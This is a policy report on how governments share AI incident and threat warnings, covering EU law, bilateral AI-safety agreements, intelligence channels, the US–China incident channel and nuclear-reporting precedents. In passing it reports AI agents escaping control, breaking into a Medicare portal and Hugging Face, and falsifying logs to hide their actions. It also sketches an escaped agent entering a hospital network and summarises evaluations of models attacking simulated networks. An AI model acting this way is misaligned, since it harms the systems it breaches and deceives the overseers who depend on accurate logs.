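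This is a good argument against replacing the national route, but a much weaker one against adding a European route. The distributor's early warning goes straight to its CSIRT regardless of what happens in Brussels. Four months may be a reasonable time to decide whether to open a legal case, and nobody should wait for that decision before restoring power. As in the Australian case, the simplest improvement would be a common form, here sent simultaneously to the CSIRT, the market regulator and the AI Office.

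### Where EU law stops

The treaties limit how much further this can go. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If Slovenia's intelligence service learned that a foreign state had tampered with the agent, it could give the details to Slovenia's CSIRT without telling Brussels anything.

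A government that relies on these articles to avoid an EU rule has to justify doing so. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had cited its security interests to justify awarding a passport-printing contract without a public tender. Austria had not shown that a tender would endanger the information it wanted to protect. In *Privacy International* (2020), the court held that a national measure does not fall outside EU law merely because its purpose is national security. But the court can hardly test a government's reasons for withholding a document if the EU institutions don't know the document exists.

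The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would cover the distributor's agent, but not a similar agent that an intelligence service used only to defend the grid.

Its confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. When authorities share confidential information about AI that police, border or asylum services use, the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing anything that could endanger public or national security. This resembles originator control but is weaker because it requires consultation rather than consent. The rules exclude sensitive operational data from the exchange.

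### The four questions, in Brussels and in Ljubljana

The AI Office can judge whether a developer followed its own safety plan from documents, logs and the model itself, so it needs to keep information confidential more than it needs access to state secrets. Finding out whether a hostile state caused a blackout does require secret intelligence, and the EU's intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, depends largely on what national services choose to send it. Moving that work to Brussels would give it to a body without its own sources.

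Legal power has moved furthest toward Brussels. The Commission can fine an American developer and bar its model from a market of some 450 million people, which gives it far more leverage than a member state such as Slovenia would have alone. But it still depends on the member states for police officers and judges.

Accountability follows the same division. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, and the European Parliament can question commissioners or dismiss the whole Commission. These checks work reasonably well when the Commission fines a developer. They would be a poor remedy for a Slovenian family that lost power because an official in Brussels gave the electricity distributor bad advice, since Slovenia's parliament could not question that official.

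Member states kept AI in critical infrastructure under national supervision, though they moved so much else to Brussels, because supervising it takes local knowledge. The AI Office may come to understand an American model better than anyone in Ljubljana, but it is unlikely to know which hospital a burnt-out transformer supplied or whether its generator has enough fuel to last until morning.

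## Information-sharing agreements: what they carry and what they cannot

Countries outside the EU have no shared institution like the AI Office. Their AI institutes cooperate mainly through memoranda of understanding (MoUs), which are usually non-binding written statements of what governments intend to do together. Intelligence services share secret intelligence separately, under older and much stricter rules. An engineer at a waterworks takes part in neither system and hears only what her country's cyber agency is allowed to tell her and has enough staff to explain.

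### What the agreements cover

Britain signed an MoU on AI safety with the United States on 1 April 2024 and another with Australia on 25 May 2026. It announced a renewed partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026. Australia and Canada also have an agreement with each other, published in full as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). For the British agreements, the table below is based on official summaries: the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

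| | UK–US, April 2024 | Australia–Canada, March 2026 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Shared methods, infrastructure and processes | Exchange of methods and tools | Exchange of best practice | Regular exchanges |
| Test results | General promise to share information | Exchange of information on evaluations | Exchange of research findings | Exchange of information on capabilities and risks |
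| Staff exchange | To explore | To facilitate | Possible | To explore |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a public model | Joint research on testing | Joint research on testing | To explore |
| Model access | Not in the summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Incident alerts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name |
| Classified material | Not mentioned | Not authorised | Not mentioned | "Appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting |
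| Legal force | Statement of intentions | Expressly not binding | Not stated | Not stated |

A summary can omit a clause that the agreement contains, so "not mentioned" is weaker evidence than the explicit terms between Australia and Canada. Still, it is clear enough that the agreements cover methods well but provide little for anything urgent.

The Australia–Canada text shows how little such an agreement requires. It does not authorise the institutes to exchange classified information. A country that wants to pass on confidential material should "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the country that supplied it, which is much weaker than asking permission. Each side pays its own costs, no court can settle a dispute, and either government can leave with six months' notice. The most useful clause in an emergency may be the one that gave each government 30 days to name the officials in charge,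 since an Australian official who learned of a breach would at least know whom to call in Ottawa.

It is less clear whether the agreement with the United States covers model access. The British summary does not mention it, but the AI Security Institute lists sharing model access among the agreement's aims. The institutes promised to share information, but only as far as laws and "contracts" allow. If a developer lets the British institute test a model on condition that it keeps the results private, the agreement does not override that condition. Developers can therefore limit who else sees what evaluators learn, which is similar to originator control.

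Only the Canadian partnership has an explicit route for sensitive material. It relies on the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is sensible, because the secure systems and vetted staff already exist. But Britain could not offer the same clause to Kenya, a Network member outside the Five Eyes. The announcement also does not explain what counts as sensitive or who decides which channel to use.

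### Whether the British–American partnership still works

British ministers did not need a vote in Parliament for the 2024 UK-US agreement. The technology secretary signed it and told MPs two weeks later (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). Governments can conclude such an agreement quickly because it needs no vote, but this also makes it easy for them to neglect.

The two governments tried to build on their 2024 agreement in September 2025 with the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, the two institutes were to work on best practice in measurement, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The deal was to operate only alongside "substantive progress"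 on a separate trade deal. Three months later the United States suspended the technology deal. British officials said Washington had pushed for trade concessions in other areas, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The technology deal left existing agreements unchanged, so its suspension did not formally end the 2024 agreement.

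The institutes were still testing together in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. A week after the release, CAISI (2026) published the results of a joint assessment with the British institute. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

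That one success matters more than the averages because the model was about to become free to download. Three months earlier, only Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. Both governments learned this from one set of tests, and everyone else could too.

But Kimi K3 was an easy case, since neither government needed an American developer's goodwill to test it. The partnership did not stop the White House from asking in September that new models be kept from the British institute. After the reversal in October, The Indian Express reported that the institute was working with the US government to assess the latest models. The partnership therefore still seems to be active, but it works best when neither side has much to lose by sharing.

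### How a secret crosses a border

Before a government sends classified information to another country, it usually wants a general security agreement. This sets out how the two countries' classification levels correspond, how each must store and transport documents, and what happens after a leak. The agreement requires the recipient to protect what it receives but does not require either country to share anything.

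The people who read the material need security clearances and a reason to see it. Japan signed a security agreement with the United States in 2007, but a Japanese law extending a clearance system for economic security information to people in private companies took effect only in May 2025. The United States sponsors clearances for some staff at infrastructure companies. These clearances are of limited help because a cleared manager can read a report in a secure room but cannot tell the engineer why she has to disconnect the pumps.

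Under originator control, the recipient has to ask the sender before showing the report even to its own water companies. This can be frustrating in an emergency, but it helps protect sources. If only four people in a criminal group knew the date of an attack, a warning that included the date would reveal to the group that one of the four had talked.

Intelligence services therefore write sanitised versions, which leave out whatever could identify the source or the method. Some reports put the full account above a "tear line" and a shorter text below it, which the recipient can detach and pass on. Services also post liaison officers to each other's headquarters. These officers can ask in person whether one more sentence can go into the sanitised version and explain why their own country needs it.

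Most cyber warnings are unclassified and travel between CSIRTs under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST, the worldwide forum of response teams, maintains:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, such as other water companies, but not for publication.
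- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

Anyone who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows must ask the source. This is a milder form of originator control that depends on trust instead of criminal law. The label only controls who can read the warning. Sanitising is a separate step that changes what the warning contains. A badly sanitised warning can expose a source even at TLP:RED, and a carefully written one may be safe to publish.

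### A warning about water systems, from start to finish

Suppose an informer tells Country A's intelligence service on Monday that a criminal group is using an AI model to write attacks on one make of pump controller. The group plans to attack water companies in Country B on Friday night. Country A belongs to both the Five Eyes and the Network.

If Country B is a Five Eyes member as well, the warning might travel like this:

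1. Analysts in A remove whatever would identify the informer and send the report to B's signals intelligence agency that evening. B's analysts can no longer judge the informer for themselves and have to rely on A's description of him as reliable.
2. B's agency checks the report against its own intelligence. It knows the group, the model, the controller and the date, but cannot yet tell anyone at a water company.
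3. On Tuesday B asks A to clear a sanitised version. A agrees to name the make of controller but not the group, and insists on "this week" instead of "Friday night". This protects the informer, but the water companies lose the exact deadline.
4. On Wednesday morning B's cyber agency labels the warning TLP:AMBER and telephones the companies that use the controller. The agency adds something that A could not have supplied, because it knows which plants can run by hand.

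The agency tells the engineer to cut remote access to her controllers by Thursday evening, save the logs and report any unexpected commands. She does not learn who the attackers are or how anyone knows about them. Running the plant by hand needs extra staff on every shift, so she has to trust the agency enough to pay for them. If the warning proves wrong, she can complain to the agency, and B's parliament can question the minister responsible for it.

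Now suppose that B belongs only to the Network and has no security agreement with A. B's AI institute can ask A's institute about test methods, but the Network has no secure channel, and A's institute may not have heard about the informer. The warning has to go from A's cyber agency to B's national CSIRT, after A has written a version safe for unvetted readers. This version might arrive on Thursday and refer to "increased interest" in one make of controller. B's CSIRT cannot ask how good the source is, and it has a day to decide whether vague foreign advice justifies taking dozens of plants off remote control. It is responsible for the decision, though it has seen much less of the evidence than a Five Eyes counterpart would have.

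If B belongs to neither group, it may have to wait for a public advisory. A might not publish one before Friday, because the attackers could read it too. If B also has no national CSIRT, no one in the country is responsible for noticing the advisory, translating it or checking that it applies to local equipment.

| What A knows | Operator in a Five Eyes country | Operator in a Network-only country | Operator in neither group |
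|---|---|---|---|
| The informer and the group | No | No | No |
| The use of an AI model | In outline | Perhaps | Perhaps, in a later advisory |
| The make of controller | Yes | Yes, if A clears it | Only once A publishes it |
| The timing | "This week" | Vague | None |
| What to do | Steps for that plant | General steps, which the CSIRT adapts | General steps |
| Likely arrival | Wednesday | Thursday | Possibly after the attack |
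| Who answers for the advice in B | The cyber agency and its minister | The CSIRT and its minister | Possibly nobody |

The days in this example are guesses, and real cases will differ. France and Japan are outside the Five Eyes but have capable intelligence services and their own security agreements, so they would hear much more than the third column shows, though not because of the Network. A Five Eyes member, meanwhile, may learn nothing if the originator thinks any warning would endanger the informer.

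American policy also has an exception for threats to life. Since 2015 the intelligence agencies have had a duty to warn intended victims, including foreigners, of an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. They can waive it if a warning would unduly endanger sources or methods. The duty would probably cover a plan to poison a town's water but not one to lock the water company's billing system.

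An AI institute can do little in those five days, even in a well-connected country, because a fast evaluation, such as Britain's evaluation of Mythos Preview, takes about that long. An earlier test could still help the cyber agency judge whether the informer's story is plausible. If B's institute has already published a result on the same model, B's cyber agency can use it without asking anyone.

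### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The Five Eyes cyber agencies published joint advice on AI for company boards and executives in June 2026. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote of the change that advanced models would bring. Six officials signed the advice because the United States had two signatories, one each from the NSA and CISA.

The statement recommends five actions: connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, dealing with obsolete systems, tightening control over who has access, and rehearsing the response to an attack. The agencies admit that these actions "are not new". The statement does not name a group, a model or a flaw, and it includes no technical details that a defender could search for in a computer's logs. If the warning drew on classified intelligence, the statement contains almost none of it.

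The Five Eyes warning may be more useful to a board member than to an engineer at a waterworks, who already knows that her equipment is old. A security chief who has failed for years to get money to replace old equipment can now show the board that five governments call such systems "strategic liabilities". Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) also quotes an expert who called AI risk a problem "we cannot patch our way out of".

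The agencies released the joint statement nationally. Australia's ASD published its version, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), on 22 June, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) on 23 June. On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), which describes itself as the government's "technical and operational authority for cyber security", urged Canadian organisations to act. A Canadian company that follows the advice therefore has a Canadian body to contact and hold accountable, while none of the six officials is accountable to a company in Ghana that follows the same advice.

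Published test results can be more specific than joint advice. On 1 December the British institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

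The test had important limits. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. In a separate post, Peter Haigh of the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Other countries can use the institute's measurement for free, but they need their own body like the NCSC to work out what it means for their hospitals and banks.

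### Evidence from earlier cyber warnings

Cyber agencies have shared warnings for decades, with mixed results. In November 2023, hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, including one at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Within about a week, four American agencies and Israel's cyber directorate published joint advice that named the make of controller and told operators to change the default password, 1111, and take the equipment off the public internet. The warning was good because it was quick, specific and simple enough for a small utility to follow in an afternoon. Israel belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the Network, so formal membership evidently mattered less than a shared problem.

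Around the same time, hackers cut off the water to about 180 homes in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days, reportedly by attacking the same make of equipment. A small rural water scheme may have nobody whose job includes reading American advisories.

Other warnings came very late. In February 2024 the Five Eyes agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had kept access to American infrastructure networks, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies gave detailed advice on how to find the intruders. But some of the world's best-informed intelligence services took years to detect them, and members of an agreement cannot warn each other about a threat that none of them has noticed.

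Private warnings to individual victims can work well. In early 2023 CISA began warning organisations when criminals had broken into their systems but had not yet encrypted their data for ransom. In the first few months it warned more than 60, and said that many had removed the intruders in time. It passed tips about foreign victims to their national CSIRTs. Such a warning is usable because it gives one organisation a specific thing to look for, but when the victim is foreign, someone at the CSIRT has to be on duty to forward it.

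Automatic sharing has done less well. In 2024, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the number of technical indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. A system with many members may therefore depend on one of them for most of its information.

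These cases are not a representative sample, and agencies publicise their successes more readily than their failures. Specialists seem to think information sharing could be improved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked better sharing of information and incident reports second among all priorities for importance, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers check the work with this conflict in mind.

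### What an agreement cannot do, and some partial remedies

An agreement between two governments does not bind a company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill, and an MoU with another institute in the same position does not change that. In the example, B might want the model's developer to close the group's accounts. If the developer is in A, A's government can ask it to, and a national law might compel it, but B can only ask A to make the request. No one can switch the model off if the group has downloaded it.

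Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI developers. This would help with models that run on a developer's own servers, because a developer that knew which group to look for could search its records for the group's activity. But closing the group's accounts too soon might expose the informer, so the agency that produced the intelligence would still want a say in the timing.

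Institutes can more easily improve sharing through their contracts with developers. When an institute negotiates access to a model, it can ask the developer for permission to share certain findings, such as a way to bypass the safeguards against attacks on infrastructure, with named partner institutes. The developer may refuse, but an institute that waits until it has found something alarming will have to negotiate when the developer has the most to lose.

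An agreement also cannot guarantee access to a model, as Britain discovered in September. Longer notice periods might help a little, but a government that wants to stop sharing can send less while the agreement stays in force.

Release rules agreed in advance could reduce the delays that originator control causes without abolishing that control. The originator could write the sanitised text at the same time as the full report, as it already does with a tear line. Partners could also agree that when lives are at risk, the recipient may pass on the make of equipment and the protective steps after a fixed period, perhaps six hours, unless the originator objects. In the example, B's water companies would then have heard on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Cautious services might respond by putting less into their reports. This should be less likely if the rule covers only what operators should do,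 and excludes who the attackers are and how the information was obtained.

Several small states that cannot afford their own secure facilities could jointly pay for one, with vetted staff and approved computer systems, where their officials could read material that a partner would never send to an ordinary office. The partner would have to trust the security of every state with access, so it might send only what it would give to the least trusted of them. The officials would still need permission before telling an engineer what they had read there.

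Regional CSIRTs are more promising for unclassified warnings. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a regional team in Singapore, and a network connects agencies across the Pacific islands. A regional team can keep someone on duty at night, translate advisories and notice when neighbouring countries have the same problem. It cannot order a plant to shut down, and a country's parliament has little control over it, so each country still needs at least one official who can adopt the team's advice on the country's behalf and be accountable for it. Employing one such official and a deputy, with a telephone that somebody always answers, costs far less than running an intelligence service.

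Agencies can also share knowledge by seconding staff. A Kenyan analyst who spends a year at the British institute learns which colleague to call and how to read a test report, and she keeps that knowledge when she goes home. The agreements in the table call for exploring or encouraging staff exchanges but don't set a number or a date. Both would be easy to add, but a small agency loses a good analyst for the year, so the host should probably pay for a replacement or send someone in return.

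None of these measures gives a water company more engineers. Under the Australia–Canada agreement, neither government expects the other to spend anything extra, which is normal for an MoU. Australia has gone further in the Pacific, where it sends teams to help governments deal with serious cyberattacks. These teams can rebuild a server, but they arrive after the attack. The water company still needs someone already on site who can cut the remote connection and knows how to run the pumps by hand.

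## Warnings between rival states: the US–China channel and nuclear precedents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, even though they lack the trust that lets Australia and Canada promise to exchange test results. Rival states have had a duty to report nuclear accidents since 1986, and an international centre has recorded nuclear tests for more than two decades. Neither arrangement requires governments to share intelligence.

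### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in May but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that Bessent then announced an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work.

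Both governments published their accounts at the end of Xi's state visit, on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

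China's commerce ministry added that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The second session was due by the end of November.

In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent said that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models, and that they would compare methods of testing models before release. He gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be good but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem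 hovořil*. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

The Shenzhen meeting was not the promised second session. Five days later, the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as due in November, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the session took place.

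### Which incidents count, and who picks up the phone

Bessent's phrases, "serious incidents" and threats to national security, are open to broad interpretation. He has also said future talks could cover agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

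Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare statistics portal had belonged to China, the incident would have required a call under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, so officials would probably take each one more seriously. But they might not hear about a flaw that let an agent read harmless statistics and could later let it into a hospital's systems.

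The phrase "involving its models" creates a separate problem. Anyone can download Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in July. If a criminal in a third country used it against an American port, the incident would involve a Chinese model, but neither the model's developer nor the Chinese government would have any record of the attack.

Bessent and He are the only officials publicly attached to the arrangement, and neither is likely to be on duty if an alert arrives overnight. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators.

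ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An AI agent loose in a naval logistics system could fall under either channel, so the governments need to decide beforehand which one to use. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes that the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting nuclear command systems, go quickly to both leaders.

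Officials who staff the channel can report only what they know. Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has a voluntary federal scheme and state laws with narrow definitions. If the White House had promised Beijing prompt notice in June 2026, it could not have kept that promise for OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI did not know what they had done.

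### The case for regular contact, and the sceptics

As the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Before the first AI crisis*, in which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. This makes practical sense because two duty officers who exchange a test message every week will know that the line works, that "contained" means the same thing in both languages, and that the person at the other end has the authority to wake somebody up.

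Others interviewed by VOA also have modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the easiest first step is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

Sceptics point to disputes elsewhere in the relationship. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected. The Straits Times adds that AI companies have had no part in the alert system, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. Chris McGuire,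 a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

The history of US–China military hotlines supports the sceptics. In August 2022 China cancelled several regular military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Six months later, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a hotline and some practice in using it. Regular contact is useful, but governments can easily cut it off to show displeasure.

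Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks adds to this risk. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, and the tariff deal was still unfinished after Shenzhen, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Washington has already suspended a technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over trade. It would be safer to give the incident line to technical staff and keep it open whatever happens to tariffs.

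The sceptics' arguments support low expectations for the channel much better than they support not having one. A telephone and a few engineers cost almost nothing, so the channel is worth having if it works even once.

### A warning without its source

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, which escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The company discovers this and tells the US government, which sends China a message with six items:

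- when the agent entered, and which internet addresses it came from;
- which systems it reached, as far as anyone knows;
- whether it is still active;
- that no government ordered the intrusion;
- what the hospital should do first, such as revoke certain passwords;
- whom to call back.

The warning does not describe how the company built the model or what American intelligence knows about Chinese hospitals. The sender is reporting on its own side's activity, so unlike an ally passing on word of a criminal plot, it has no informer to protect.

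This works only for incidents that a country causes. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a Chinese company's AI agent had escaped, telling Beijing would reveal the interception. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The easiest way to protect secrets is to leave them out, which is possible if each government has to report only on its own developers.

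### Doubt, blame and silence

The Chinese government could not check most of the message. A state could deliberately attack a hospital and then blame a runaway agent. Even an honest sender may be wrong or late, as OpenAI was in linking its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

Governments will also hesitate to admit fault. A notice could lead to a claim for damages, embarrass a national champion or give the other country a reason for new restrictions. Officials might wait until they are certain, and by then the hospital may have found the intruder itself.

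A notice can do harm if it reassures the recipient too soon. OpenAI's first diagnosis, in early July, was a fault in an internal service. If a government had passed that diagnosis on, the recipient might have stopped investigating. First notices should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it assumes, and give a time for the next update.

A less obvious danger is that a channel with a good record can make a missed call look like an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all serious intrusions from the other country are accidents, and that its government promptly reports four out of five accidents. If no call comes, the chance that an intrusion was deliberate rises from 50% to 83%. If the government reports only one accident in five, it rises only to 56%. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, so both governments would be wise to agree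 that silence in the first weeks does not show that an intrusion was deliberate.

### The duty to report a nuclear accident

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had picked up the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force that October, and both the United States and China have joined it.

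The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply any information it has on the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective steps it has taken. It may mark this later information as confidential. Every member must name a contact point available at all hours.

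A US–China agreement could easily copy most of this, including the contact point. The convention also handles military secrecy sensibly by making it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them. An AI channel could likewise require notice of civilian incidents and leave the reporting of military ones to each government's discretion.

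The weak point is enforcement. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state ever reported an accident. Levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. A vague threshold for reporting AI incidents would let governments make the same argument.

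### North Korea's test of September 2017

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty separates measuring an event from deciding what it was. The treaty is not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its monitoring system already operates from Vienna nonetheless.

1. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground and the oceans, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles or gases. They sign their data digitally so that the host country can't alter it unnoticed.
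2. Computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna combine the signals and estimate the time, place and size of each event.
3. Analysts correct the computers' list and screen out events that look natural. An explosion, for instance, usually produces weaker waves along the earth's surface than an earthquake whose deeper waves are equally strong.
4. Member states receive the raw data as well as the analysis, and can run their own. The treaty leaves the final judgement on what an event was to them.

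On 3 September 2017, at 03:30 Greenwich time, the stations recorded a large event at North Korea's nuclear test site. The head of the Vienna organisation called it an unusual seismic event, said it was bigger than the one a year earlier and in almost the same place, and discussed what it would mean if confirmed as a nuclear test. The centre first put the magnitude at 5.8 and later at 6.1. It also recorded a smaller event about eight and a half minutes later, probably an underground collapse.

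North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Other governments agreed that the explosion was nuclear but not on its size. South Korea, using its own magnitude of 5.7, estimated 50 kilotons. Japan began at 70 kilotons and rose to 160 as the centre revised its figure. A common formula for explosions in hard rock explains most of the gap. With magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons,

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

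A magnitude of 5.7 corresponds to a yield of about 46 kilotons, and 6.1 to about 158. South Korea later found traces of radioactive xenon but could not tell what type of bomb had produced them.

Eight days after the test, China and the United States joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote to impose new sanctions. Each could examine the same seismic records, so neither had to share intelligence or trust the other's scientists. North Korea's announcement also made the judgement unusually easy.

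| | 1986 convention | Test-ban monitoring | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the event | The state responsible, though neighbours may detect fallout | Stations in many countries | Mostly the developer or the victim |
| Who decides what it was | The state responsible, at first | Each member state | Not settled |
| Definition of a reportable event | A release that could matter across a border | None needed; the stations record everything they can | "Serious" incidents |
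| Contact at all hours | Required | Data arrives continuously | Not announced |

### Seismic waves and server logs

AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that training an advanced model requires huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have six to 59 manufacturers each. He therefore proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the Network and eventually inspect data centres. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and auditors could detect this without seeing what it was calculating.

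Belfield's comparison is about training. It is much less help with incidents, because an agent breaking into a website uses little electricity and its activity looks like any other internet traffic. Even for training, Belfield concedes that his proposals would be less compelling if developers learned to spread it over many sites, or if adding computing power stopped improving models.

A nuclear test sends seismic waves across borders, so North Korea could not stop Japan from measuring them. The evidence of an AI incident, by contrast, is in the developer's records and the victim's logs, which their owners can withhold or delete. An international data centre for AI would therefore have almost nothing to analyse until governments required companies to contribute data. Website operators could play a role similar to that of the European stations that detected the ruthenium by sharing signs of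 intrusion from their own logs, but many keep poor logs.

Digital signatures are worth borrowing, though. Each day, a developer could lodge a digital fingerprint of its agents' logs with an outside body without handing over the logs. After an incident, investigators could check whether anyone had altered the logs since. This check would not detect an agent that had falsified its logs before the company recorded them.

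Sensors also cannot record intentions. The Vienna centre can measure an explosion but not determine why someone set it off. In the Chengdu example, China would mainly want to know whether the intrusion was an accident. A shared data centre could offer only clues, such as whether the agent had attacked many unrelated targets.

### Sensitive data in international hands

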